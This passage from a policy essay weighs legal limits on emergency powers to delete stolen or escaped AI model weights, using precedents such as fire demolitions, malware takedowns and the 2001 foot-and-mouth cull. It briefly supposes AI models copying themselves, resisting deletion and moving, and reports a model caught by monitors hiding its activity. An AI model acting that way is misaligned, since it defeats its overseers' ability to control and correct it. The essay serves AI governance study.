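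The operations didn't remove every copy, either. Edgar notes that the FBI cleaned only the American routers in the worldwide Chinese botnet, and that a few surviving devices may be enough for a botnet to form again. A 2011 campaign that relied on internet providers to warn their customers reduced one botnet in the United States from almost 800,000 machines to under 100,000. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes a botnet that had been spreading since 2003 when investigators disrupted it in 2026. Its machines passed commands directly to one another, so it had no centre to shut down.

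AI copies would probably be harder to delete than malware. In the Exchange and Chinese router cases, the FBI could use the malware's own functions to remove it, but a copied model might not accept a command to delete itself. It might also notice the attempt and move. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reports that human hackers tried and failed to stop the FBI from taking over a network of more than 200,000 devices.

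### The foot-and-mouth cull

Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 provides evidence for both sides of the argument. Foot-and-mouth is a highly contagious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. It kills few adult animals, but other countries stop buying meat and livestock from places that have it. Government vets confirmed the first case on 20 February, and three days later the government banned the movement of livestock nationwide.

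The ban was reversible, but it came too late. The National Audit Office reported that the virus had reached at least 57 farms before anyone confirmed the first case, and about 62 more before the ban. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse estimated that a ban imposed on 20 February would have made the epidemic between a third and a half smaller. Closing livestock markets for a few days would have done little harm if the alarm had turned out to be false.

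By late March the epidemic seemed out of control. The government was already slaughtering every susceptible animal on infected farms. It now aimed to do so within 24 hours, and to slaughter animals on neighbouring farms within 48 hours, even if they looked healthy. The government relied on mathematical models of how the virus spread. Neil Ferguson, Christl Donnelly and Roy Anderson, then at Imperial College, had found that faster slaughter on infected farms would slow the epidemic, but that controlling it quickly required culling or vaccinating animals around those farms. In their model, culling was the better option.

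The ministry could legally slaughter any animal that had the disease, was suspected of having it, or had been exposed to it. Owners received the market value of their animals, which cost the government more than £1 billion. If they refused to let the slaughter teams in, the ministry could ask a court for an injunction, though it sometimes lost. Compensation could not replace some flocks in the Cumbrian hills. These sheep were *hefted*, meaning they had learned from their mothers to stay on their own unfenced part of the hillside, and a farmer couldn't simply buy others that knew it.

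The last case was on 30 September. By then 2,026 farms had been infected, and the government had slaughtered more than six million animals on over 10,000 farms, including around 3,000 neighbouring ones. The epidemic cost the country about £8 billion.

Scientists still disagree about whether the neighbouring herds had to be killed. Ferguson and his colleagues concluded later in 2001 that culling beyond the infected farms had been essential to controlling the epidemic. Three veterinary scientists, Paul Kitching, Michael Thrusfield and Nick Taylor, argued in 2006 that the government had relied on unvalidated models. New cases peaked at 40 to 50 a day at the end of March. Infected animals take several days to show signs, so infections must have started falling before the cull of neighbouring herds could have had much effect. Laboratories also found no virus in samples from nearly a quarter of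 the supposedly infected farms they tested. A negative test doesn't prove that a farm was free of the disease, but some herds were probably killed because a neighbouring farm had been misdiagnosed.

In 2009 Michael Tildesley, Matt Keeling and colleagues, including Woolhouse, simulated the epidemic again. They found that culling neighbouring herds did reduce the total number of farms that lost their animals, even though officials in 2001 had tended to cull the lowest-risk neighbours first. But they also found that the best amount of culling depends on how easily and how far the virus spreads, and officials had only rough estimates of both in March 2001.

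The late ban supports the view that governments under-react, but the reversibility limit allows a movement ban, as it does the pause that OpenAI's staff decided against. If the government had banned movements at once, there would have been fewer infected farms and so fewer neighbouring farms to cull. The dispute over the cull also shows that a later review may settle little. Everyone in San Francisco could see the fire pass over the site of Surocco's house, but nobody can observe what the epidemic would have done without the cull, and eight years of analysis produced no agreed answer.

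Parliament then widened the power. Since 2002, ministers have been able to order the slaughter of animals that have not been exposed to the disease, if they think it will stop the disease from spreading and have published their reasons. Anyone who fears, as Gross does, that emergency measures carry over into ordinary law can cite this change.

### Hijacked airliners

All of these powers apply to property or animals. Germany tried to go further after a man stole a light aircraft in 2003, circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. Its Aviation Security Act of 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone evidently meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it.

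The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power on 15 February 2006. It held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in this way. It also held that killing innocent passengers and crew to save people on the ground would violate the victims' right to life and human dignity by treating them as mere objects.

The court rejected the argument that the passengers could be killed because they would have died anyway, as Surocco's house would have burned anyway. It held that a person's life has the same protection however little of it is left. It also doubted that a minister could be sure the passengers would die. Pilots and cabin crew had told the judges that people on the ground seldom know exactly what is happening on board. Passengers might already be overpowering the hijackers when the minister gave the order.

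The court's dignity objection did not apply to a plane carrying only the attackers. The act's milder measures, such as forcing a plane to land or firing warning shots, also stayed in force. Deleting a model would therefore not raise the court's main objection, but setting off an electromagnetic pulse that was certain to kill uninvolved people probably would. The ruling binds only German authorities, and other countries may set different limits.

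### What carries over to AI

| Precedent | Trigger | Permanent act | Check on officials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco fire, 1849 | Apparent necessity, in good faith | Blowing up a house | A lawsuit afterwards | Fire took the site within minutes; owners got nothing |
| Chicago food, 1906 | Food unfit to eat | Destroying it without a hearing | A lawsuit in which officials must prove they were right | Court upheld the power |
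| Ships at sea, 1969 treaty | Grave and imminent danger of pollution | Any necessary and proportionate measure, including destruction | Consultation unless extremely urgent; payment for excess damage | Gave states a clear right to act outside their own waters |
| Malware, 2021 and 2023 | Probable cause | Deleting the intruders' files | A warrant beforehand; notice to owners afterwards | Removed the targeted files, but not always the whole network |
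| Foot-and-mouth, 2001 | Disease, suspicion or exposure | Killing herds | Market-value compensation; sometimes a court | Epidemic ended; need for the cull still disputed |
| German airliners, 2005 | Plane about to be used to kill | Shooting it down | Only the defence minister could order it | Struck down before anyone used it |

Fires and ships are visible and in one place. Neighbours could see which houses stood in the way of the flames, and destroying one could stop the fire there. But officials may not know that a copy of a model exists, and destroying one copy doesn't affect another on a different continent. The duty officer's key is an exception, because it is a single object in a known place.

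Location also affects who has the right to act. The 1969 treaty covers ships on the high seas, outside any country's territory. A server is nearly always in some country's territory, and that country may object if foreign officials delete files from the server. French police, who led the PlugX operation, avoided this problem by working with foreign partners, and the FBI obtained warrants for the computers in the United States.

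The argument that the property was doomed anyway also applies poorly to an AI model. The fire would have destroyed Surocco's house, but a company whose key the officer destroys loses a model it would otherwise have kept, like the owner of a healthy herd next to an infected farm. This makes the case for compensation stronger than Surocco's. The amount would also be harder to work out, since an unreleased frontier model has no market price, unlike barrels of poultry and most cattle.

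A theft may at least be easier to judge afterwards than an epidemic. Investigators with the network logs can often tell whether intruders were approaching the key or a backup had gone wrong, without simulating what would have happened otherwise. It would be much harder to establish how much damage the thieves would have done with the model, a question no court had to ask about a fire.

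## How an exception could be limited

A law that let officials "delete model weights" would let them erase either a thief's copy of a model or the only copy its developer has. Anyone drafting an exception therefore has to distinguish these cases first.

### Whose copy, and is it the last one?

An official needs to know whether the owner agreed to the copy and whether another working copy exists.

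| What officials would erase | Did the owner agree to it? | What disappears for good |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen copy, while the developer keeps the original | No | The thieves' logs and any changes they made to the model |
| A copy that an AI system made of itself | No | The record of what that copy did |
| One of several copies that a developer holds | Yes | Nothing, as long as another copy works |
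| The developer's only copy | Yes | The model |
| The only key to the developer's encrypted copies | Yes | The model, everywhere at once |

The earlier formula shows how much this matters. Suppose wiping a rented server costs its owner $200,000, or 0.01 of the $20 million units used before. Suppose also that the thieves probably have other copies, so erasing this one would avert only 50 units more harm than freezing it. Erasing it is then worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 0.02 per cent. If destroying the developer's only copy cost 20 units and averted the same amount of harm, the chance would have to be above 40 per cent.

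An official who wants to erase a stolen copy therefore hardly needs to prove that the model is dangerous. It matters more to establish that the copy really is the stolen model and that the developer still has a working original. Extortionists often copy a company's files and then encrypt or delete the originals. If thieves did that to a developer with no good backup, the stolen copy would be the last one, and a law that required only proof of theft would let officials erase it.

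Most deletions of stolen copies wouldn't need an exception. If the developer has the original and officials save the thieves' logs and changes, they can restore anything that turns out to matter. An exception is useful when there is no time to save those things, or when the copy shares a disk with other people's data.

### A closed list

A closed list names the actions officials may take and the circumstances that allow them, and forbids everything else. A short list might allow officials to erase a copy that someone took without the owner's consent and to wipe the machine holding it, but only after a theft or when a system is copying itself. Officials couldn't improvise something harsher during an emergency, and a company's lawyer could quickly check an order against the statute.

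Any such list will miss something. The treaty on oil pollution lets states act against an unlisted substance if they can prove that it is comparably dangerous. Lawmakers could adopt a similar rule for triggers, since nobody can foresee every way a model might escape. Extending the rule to permitted acts would be a mistake, because the list would no longer limit officials if they could also take any comparably justified action.

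Drafters often add a catch-all anyway. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research group, published a model bill in April 2024. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the bill as including emergency powers against imminent AI threats. According to *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by the blogger Zvi, the bill lists several specific powers and then would let the head of a new agency take "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the head thought necessary against an imminent major security risk. Those actions could include deleting a model.

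### Showing that milder steps won't work

Before taking an irreversible step, the official would have to show that reversible ones had failed or would take too long. To show failure, the official would need a record of who disconnected which machine, when, and what happened next. To show that a step is too slow, the official would compare the time it takes with the time left. For example, if the thieves need 25 more minutes and a technician needs 40 to reach the machine, unplugging it by hand would take too long.

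An official who wants to delete something can get round the requirement to try milder steps first by trying them half-heartedly or by waiting until only deletion is left. A judge could refuse the order for that reason, but refusing would mostly hurt the people the theft endangers. It would make more sense to allow the deletion and hold the official responsible for the delay afterwards.

The requirement can also waste scarce time. If an official has to try five measures one after another, the thieves may finish before the official has tried them all. The law could let the official rule out a hopeless measure with a one-sentence explanation. When a system is copying itself, there is no deadline to compare with, so the official might instead have to show that copies were multiplying faster than responders could remove them.

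### How sure the official has to be

Lawmakers could set a higher standard of proof for more damaging steps. "Reasonable grounds to believe" might be enough to freeze a server, while erasing a stolen copy would require the official to show that it was more likely than not stolen. Destroying anything unique would require clear and convincing evidence, the standard American courts use when a claim must be highly probable. A judge could also apply different standards to different facts. For example, the judge might accept modest evidence that a model is dangerous but require near certainty that the original survives.

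This is stricter than the formula. In the first example, destroying the key was worthwhile whenever the chance of theft was above 6.7 per cent. Courts don't give "clear and convincing" a number, but suppose it means about 75 per cent. An official who put the chance of theft at 50 per cent would then have to leave the key alone, and the expected loss would be 200 units instead of 70. The extra 130 units are the result of guarding against officials who exaggerate. This extra loss is largest for the worst dangers, because there is bound to be little evidence about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

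### A duty judge

An official who has to persuade someone outside the government cannot act on a grudge alone. A duty judge, on call at all hours, could hear the request by telephone and sign an order electronically.

How much this helps depends on how often the judge refuses unjustified requests. If an official had asked to delete something after each of the earlier detector's 1,094 alarms, 95 of the requests would have been justified, because 95 of the alarms were real. A judge who approved 95 per cent of the justified requests and 20 per cent of the others would have allowed about 90 justified deletions and 200 mistaken ones, raising the share of correct deletions from 8.7 to 31 per cent. A judge who approved every justified request and 90 per cent of the others would have raised it only to 9.6 per cent.

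American judges may well be closer to the second example. *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (McPherson, 2026) reports that courts generally give the executive wide deference on national security, though they have also warned that a hands-off approach encourages governments to invoke national security to escape meaningful review. A judge on the telephone at midnight, hearing only from officials, has even less reason to feel confident about refusing. An independent engineer on call and a lawyer to speak for the absent owner would help.

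Drafters also need to decide what happens if no judge answers. If the official may then act alone, officials will probably report too often that no judge was available. It is safer to keep three judges on call. If each misses one call in ten, for unrelated reasons, all three will miss the same call only once in a thousand.

The judge's signature would also help confirm that an order is genuine. Perez argues that any system for stopping AI has to check who is giving the order, because an impostor could otherwise take it over. A hosting company could refuse to delete anything unless both the official and the judge had digitally signed the order. Its staff then wouldn't have to decide whether a caller really worked for the government.

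### Keeping a preservation copy safe

A preservation copy should go to a body that neither the official nor the company controls, and nobody should be able to run the copy alone. Engineers could encrypt it and split the key among a court, the company and a technical institute, so that any two of them could open it together.

Chatham House, a London think tank, wants governments to designate their AI safety institutes as public technical authorities for a crisis, partly because the institutes already have agreements with the leading developers. That would make them obvious candidates to hold copies. But Britain's institute is part of a government department, so it is not independent of ministers.

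Moving the weights elsewhere may take longer than the emergency lasts. It is quicker to encrypt them where they are, which takes minutes on a fast disk, and send only the key elsewhere. The files are then useless to anyone without the key, but a court can still restore them. However, intruders who still control the machine might capture the key as engineers create it.

Someone could also steal the sealed copy. RAND has warned that if models improve rapidly, protecting their weights well enough will require much larger investments, starting immediately. A court's evidence room would fall far short of the security needed, and a vault holding dangerous models from several companies would be one of the world's most attractive targets.

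Suppose thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the copy and would do 1,000 units of harm with it. The expected harm from keeping it is then 10 units a year. If there is an even chance that the deletion was a mistake, and the model is worth 20 units to its developer, the copy's expected value is 10 units. It is therefore worth keeping for about a year, and the law could set a date by which the reviewer must return or destroy it. When the developer still has the original, investigators need only the logs and the thieves' changes, so officials could avoid the risk by not keeping the weights.

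A preservation copy can also be unreadable when somebody needs it. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them, and the same precaution would make sense here.

### Reasons, deadlines and review

Written reasons commit an official to an explanation before anyone knows how things turned out. They can be short, covering only the machine, the evidence of theft, the milder steps considered, who has the original, and what the deletion will destroy. If there is no time to write them, the official could dictate them to the judge and sign a transcript in the morning. They are worth little if officials can just write "national security". McPherson complains that the second Trump administration has given that justification for many environmental and energy measures with little explanation of how security was at stake or how the measures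 would help.

Permission to delete should expire quickly, for example after six hours, so that officials can't save it and use it after the facts have changed. A freeze also needs a deadline, conditions for restarting the server, and someone who can certify that the owner has met them.

Officials can get round a short time limit on an order by renewing it. In *Grand Trunk Corporation v. TSA*, a court case about federal cybersecurity directives for railways, a directive from July 2024 expired the following May. The Transportation Security Administration replaced it with one that the court called "substantively identical", and the railway company had to file another challenge.

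The law can also decide who benefits when a review is delayed. Under H.R. 9917, silence from the Secretary counts as a refusal, so delay helps the government. A federal law on chemical plants, reproduced by CustomsMobile, does the opposite. If a plant's owner challenges an emergency order and the review takes more than 30 days, the order lapses unless the Secretary finds in writing that the imminent threat continues. That exception is a weakness, because it lets the official who gave the order keep it in force.

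Neither rule quite suits deletion. Both require the owner to complain, which a small hosting company may not bother to do, and nothing can be restored when a deletion order lapses. The law could instead start a review after every deletion and require compensation if the government doesn't prove its case within 30 days. That would follow the Chicago food case, in which the inspectors had to prove they had been right.

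### Liability for bad faith

To deter abuse without frightening honest officials, the government could pay for honest mistakes and make officials pay personally for acting in bad faith.

Bad faith is hard to prove, since an official with a grudge can usually find a respectable reason. The law would be easier to enforce if it named particular acts, such as hiding evidence from the judge, falsely claiming to have tried a step, or destroying the preservation copy without permission.

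The exception should also protect staff who refuse any deletion order that lacks the judge's signature. Under the 2024 model bill, anyone who ignored an emergency order and made no effort to comply would have committed a felony, punishable, according to Zvi, by 10 to 25 years in prison. An engineer facing that penalty would probably delete before questioning the order.

### What the drafts allow

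Perez proposes emergency orders to the firms that control AI infrastructure, such as cloud companies, model hosts, and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. An agency could require them to interrupt a particular activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to identify the activity, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and state the conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and the people affected could get a prompt review.

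Perez also explains why such orders need legal force. Security companies and internet registries fought the Conficker worm as volunteers, and one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

The 2024 model bill went much further. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile opinion piece, quotes provisions that would let officials "seize, sequester, or encrypt model weights", keep named people away from AI systems and hardware, and impose a general moratorium on frontier AI. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* objected to such powers for similar reasons. But most of these powers are reversible. Officials can return seized weights, and a court can restore encrypted ones if somebody keeps the key.

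The bill's emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval, as Green-Lowe (2024) pointed out to one critic in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. With that approval, according to Zvi, an emergency could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it further.

| Draft | Trigger | Harshest measure it names | Time limit | Could officials order a deletion? |
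|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez's infrastructure orders | Serious, imminent harm | Interrupting a particular activity | Short, with fresh evidence for renewal | No |
| 2024 model bill | Imminent major security risk | Seizing or encrypting weights; a general moratorium | Two months, or a year with the president's approval | Perhaps, under the catch-all |
| H.R. 9917 | An incident that has already occurred | Shutdown | None | Not without breaching the duty to preserve |

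None of these drafts explicitly mentions deletion. The model bill and the British amendment, with its "any other action" clause, might permit it, but only through vague wording, and neither sets out special safeguards for it. However, Center for AI Policy (2025) says that the emergency procedures in the center's 2025 successor bill include compensation for innocent parties. That bill applies only to developers who spend $1 billion or more on training.

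H.R. 9917 requires more checks afterwards than the other two. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary would have to verify that a company had obeyed, for example by inspecting its premises, and report to Congress on the decision and every action ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the report.

All these powers depend on officials hearing about the danger in time. H.R. 9917 would give companies 15 days to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act, another bill drafted in July 2026, would require developers to hire independent verifiers. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Representative Trahan, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025)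 proposes immediate notice, within 24 hours at most, after which an agency would coordinate emergency containment. A theft can be over in less than a day, so even a 24-hour deadline could be too late.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials act before a catastrophe happens, because its trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, is defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that companies would have to report unauthorised access to their weights even if it had done no harm, while the government could act only on large events.

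### A stolen model on a rented server

Suppose Congress has passed a law with all the limits described above. A hosting company in Ohio then finds a one-terabyte file on a rented server. The file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, matches that of a stolen frontier model.

| Time | What happens | Who decides | May officials delete the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | The hosting company reports the match | The company | No |
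| 21:10 | The duty officer orders a freeze: stop the server and block its traffic | The officer alone, on reasonable grounds | No; the freeze may be enough |
| 21:40 | The developer opens its offline backup and confirms that it works | The developer | No; the freeze is holding |
| 22:00 | The company sends the server's logs to a court's storage | The officer | No |
| 23:15 | Intruders with an administrator's password restart the server and send out 9 per cent of the file; staff freeze it again at 23:27 | The company's staff | No; changing the passwords may work |
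| 23:50 | The intruders get back in and send out another 15 per cent before staff stop them at 00:10 | The officer, who calls the duty judge | Not without the judge |
| 00:45 | The judge approves the deletion until 06:00 | The judge | Yes |
| 00:52 | The company checks both signatures and erases the file | The company | Done |
| 09:00 | The officer files written reasons, and the automatic review begins | A court | |

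The judge first asks why nobody can unplug the server. The officer can show that this would be too slow, because the building has no staff at night and the nearest technician will arrive at 03:00. The remaining 76 per cent of the file would take 101 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second, so if the intruders had got back in at 00:10, they could have finished at 01:51. The officer can also show that the freeze has failed twice. The network supplier could cut off the whole building sooner, but the officer can show that this could lead to deaths because it would also disconnect an ambulance service.

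The lawyer for the unknown customer asks whether the developer might have licensed this copy. The developer has checked and found no licence for that server. The engineer on call confirms that nobody else's data is on the disk and that the court has the logs. Only changes the thieves made since the match would be lost, and the judge accepts that.

If the technician had been 20 minutes away, the judge would have had to refuse. If the developer's backup hadn't opened, the stolen file might have been the last copy, and the judge could have allowed staff only to encrypt it and send the key to the court. If the thieves had retrained the model, its fingerprint wouldn't have matched, and the officer might have spent the night trying to identify it.

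Deleting the file probably won't end the theft. The thieves may have other copies, and 24 per cent of this one is now on another server. The officer can order a freeze there too if that server is in the United States, but would need foreign help if it is abroad. The deletion is still worthwhile because it does so little harm.

### The same rules and a developer's own weights

Suppose the same officer asks the same judge to order that every copy of an American developer's model be destroyed. Monitors have caught the model hiding what it was doing, and the officer thinks it is too dangerous to exist.

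Once the officer explains that the developer made the copies itself, the judge can refuse without deciding how dangerous the model is. The list covers only copies taken without the owner's consent.

The request would fail even if lawmakers had put a developer's own weights on the list. The developer can switch the model off and move the weights to restricted storage, as OpenAI did in July, and nobody is fighting it for control of the machines, so the officer can't show that milder steps have failed or would be too slow. An order to destroy every copy would also rule out a preservation copy. The officer can still order the developer to isolate the model overnight and ask a court to consider ordering its destruction after a full hearing.

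An official might try to get round this limit by making the developer's copy unauthorised. The 2024 model bill would have required separate permits for hardware, training, holding weights and deployment, and would have let the president suspend permits in an emergency. If "unauthorised" meant "without a permit", officials could suspend the developer's permit and delete the weights the same day. To prevent this, the law would have to define "unauthorised" as "without the owner's consent".

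The duty officer with the decryption key has a better case, because thieves may be about to take the model. But the officer has only a suspicion, which falls well short of the clear and convincing evidence needed to destroy something unique. So this request fails too. If the theft is real, the thieves may get a model that the officer would have destroyed under the formula. Lawmakers could solve most of this problem by requiring the largest developers to leave a second key with an independent holder.

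### Do exceptions widen?

Opponents of any exception expect it to grow. An exception for stolen copies might come to include copies whose ownership is disputed, then copies that a developer kept in breach of a permit, and finally any weights that officials consider too dangerous to keep, even if nobody proposed that last step at the start.

Other emergency powers give some support to this fear. In Britain, Parliament widened the power to slaughter healthy animals after the foot-and-mouth epidemic. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, two law professors discussed in Yale Journal on Regulation, think presidents can use emergency powers for good, but even they write that executives have often "used emergencies to circumvent the standard democratic or legal process". In a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, the speaker expects AI crises to expand the American president's emergency powers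 further.

Some recent bills would make it easy for officials to stretch emergency powers. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would restrict the military's use of autonomous weapons, but the Secretary of War could waive a restriction for up to a year at a time in "extraordinary" national security circumstances. *AI #161 Part 2* predicts that officials would use such a power routinely. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary who gives the orders would also make annual updates to the definitions of the companies and technology they cover.

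When Congress rejects an agency's rule, the agency normally can't reissue substantially the same one. The 2024 model bill would have treated a rule as different if a single threshold changed by 20 per cent. If Congress had rejected a rule for models trained with 10^24 operations, the agency could have reissued it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^24. Zvi, who liked most of the bill, wanted this provision removed.

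The main reply is that officials may ignore a ban that has no exceptions. Zvi argues that the American government can already shut down a dangerous AI project, regardless of statute. He dislikes emergency powers even more "when you do it anyway and call it something else". If so, it would be better to write the power down and attach conditions to it.

The government's conduct in 2026 fits this description. A week before the order against Fable, the president signed an executive order stating that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory approval of new models. Perez reports that OpenAI then delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, had complained that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Officials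 could also turn to other laws. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, identified the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as especially promising for overseeing AI without new legislation.

But in all these examples officials delayed or suspended a model, so none shows that officials would delete one even if the law forbade it. A government willing to ignore a ban might also ignore the conditions of an exception, by skipping the judge or keeping no copy. The reply is more convincing for officials like the duty officer, who want to obey the law and need to know what it allows, than for officials who don't want to obey it.

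Lawmakers could make it harder for an exception to spread unnoticed by fixing its definitions in the statute, letting it expire after a few years unless renewed, and publishing how many requests judges approve and refuse. A judge who refuses one request in five on average would have about a 1 per cent chance of approving 20 in a row, so a run that long would be a warning. But it might take decades to collect 20 requests, since nobody has yet reported finding a stolen frontier model on a rented server.
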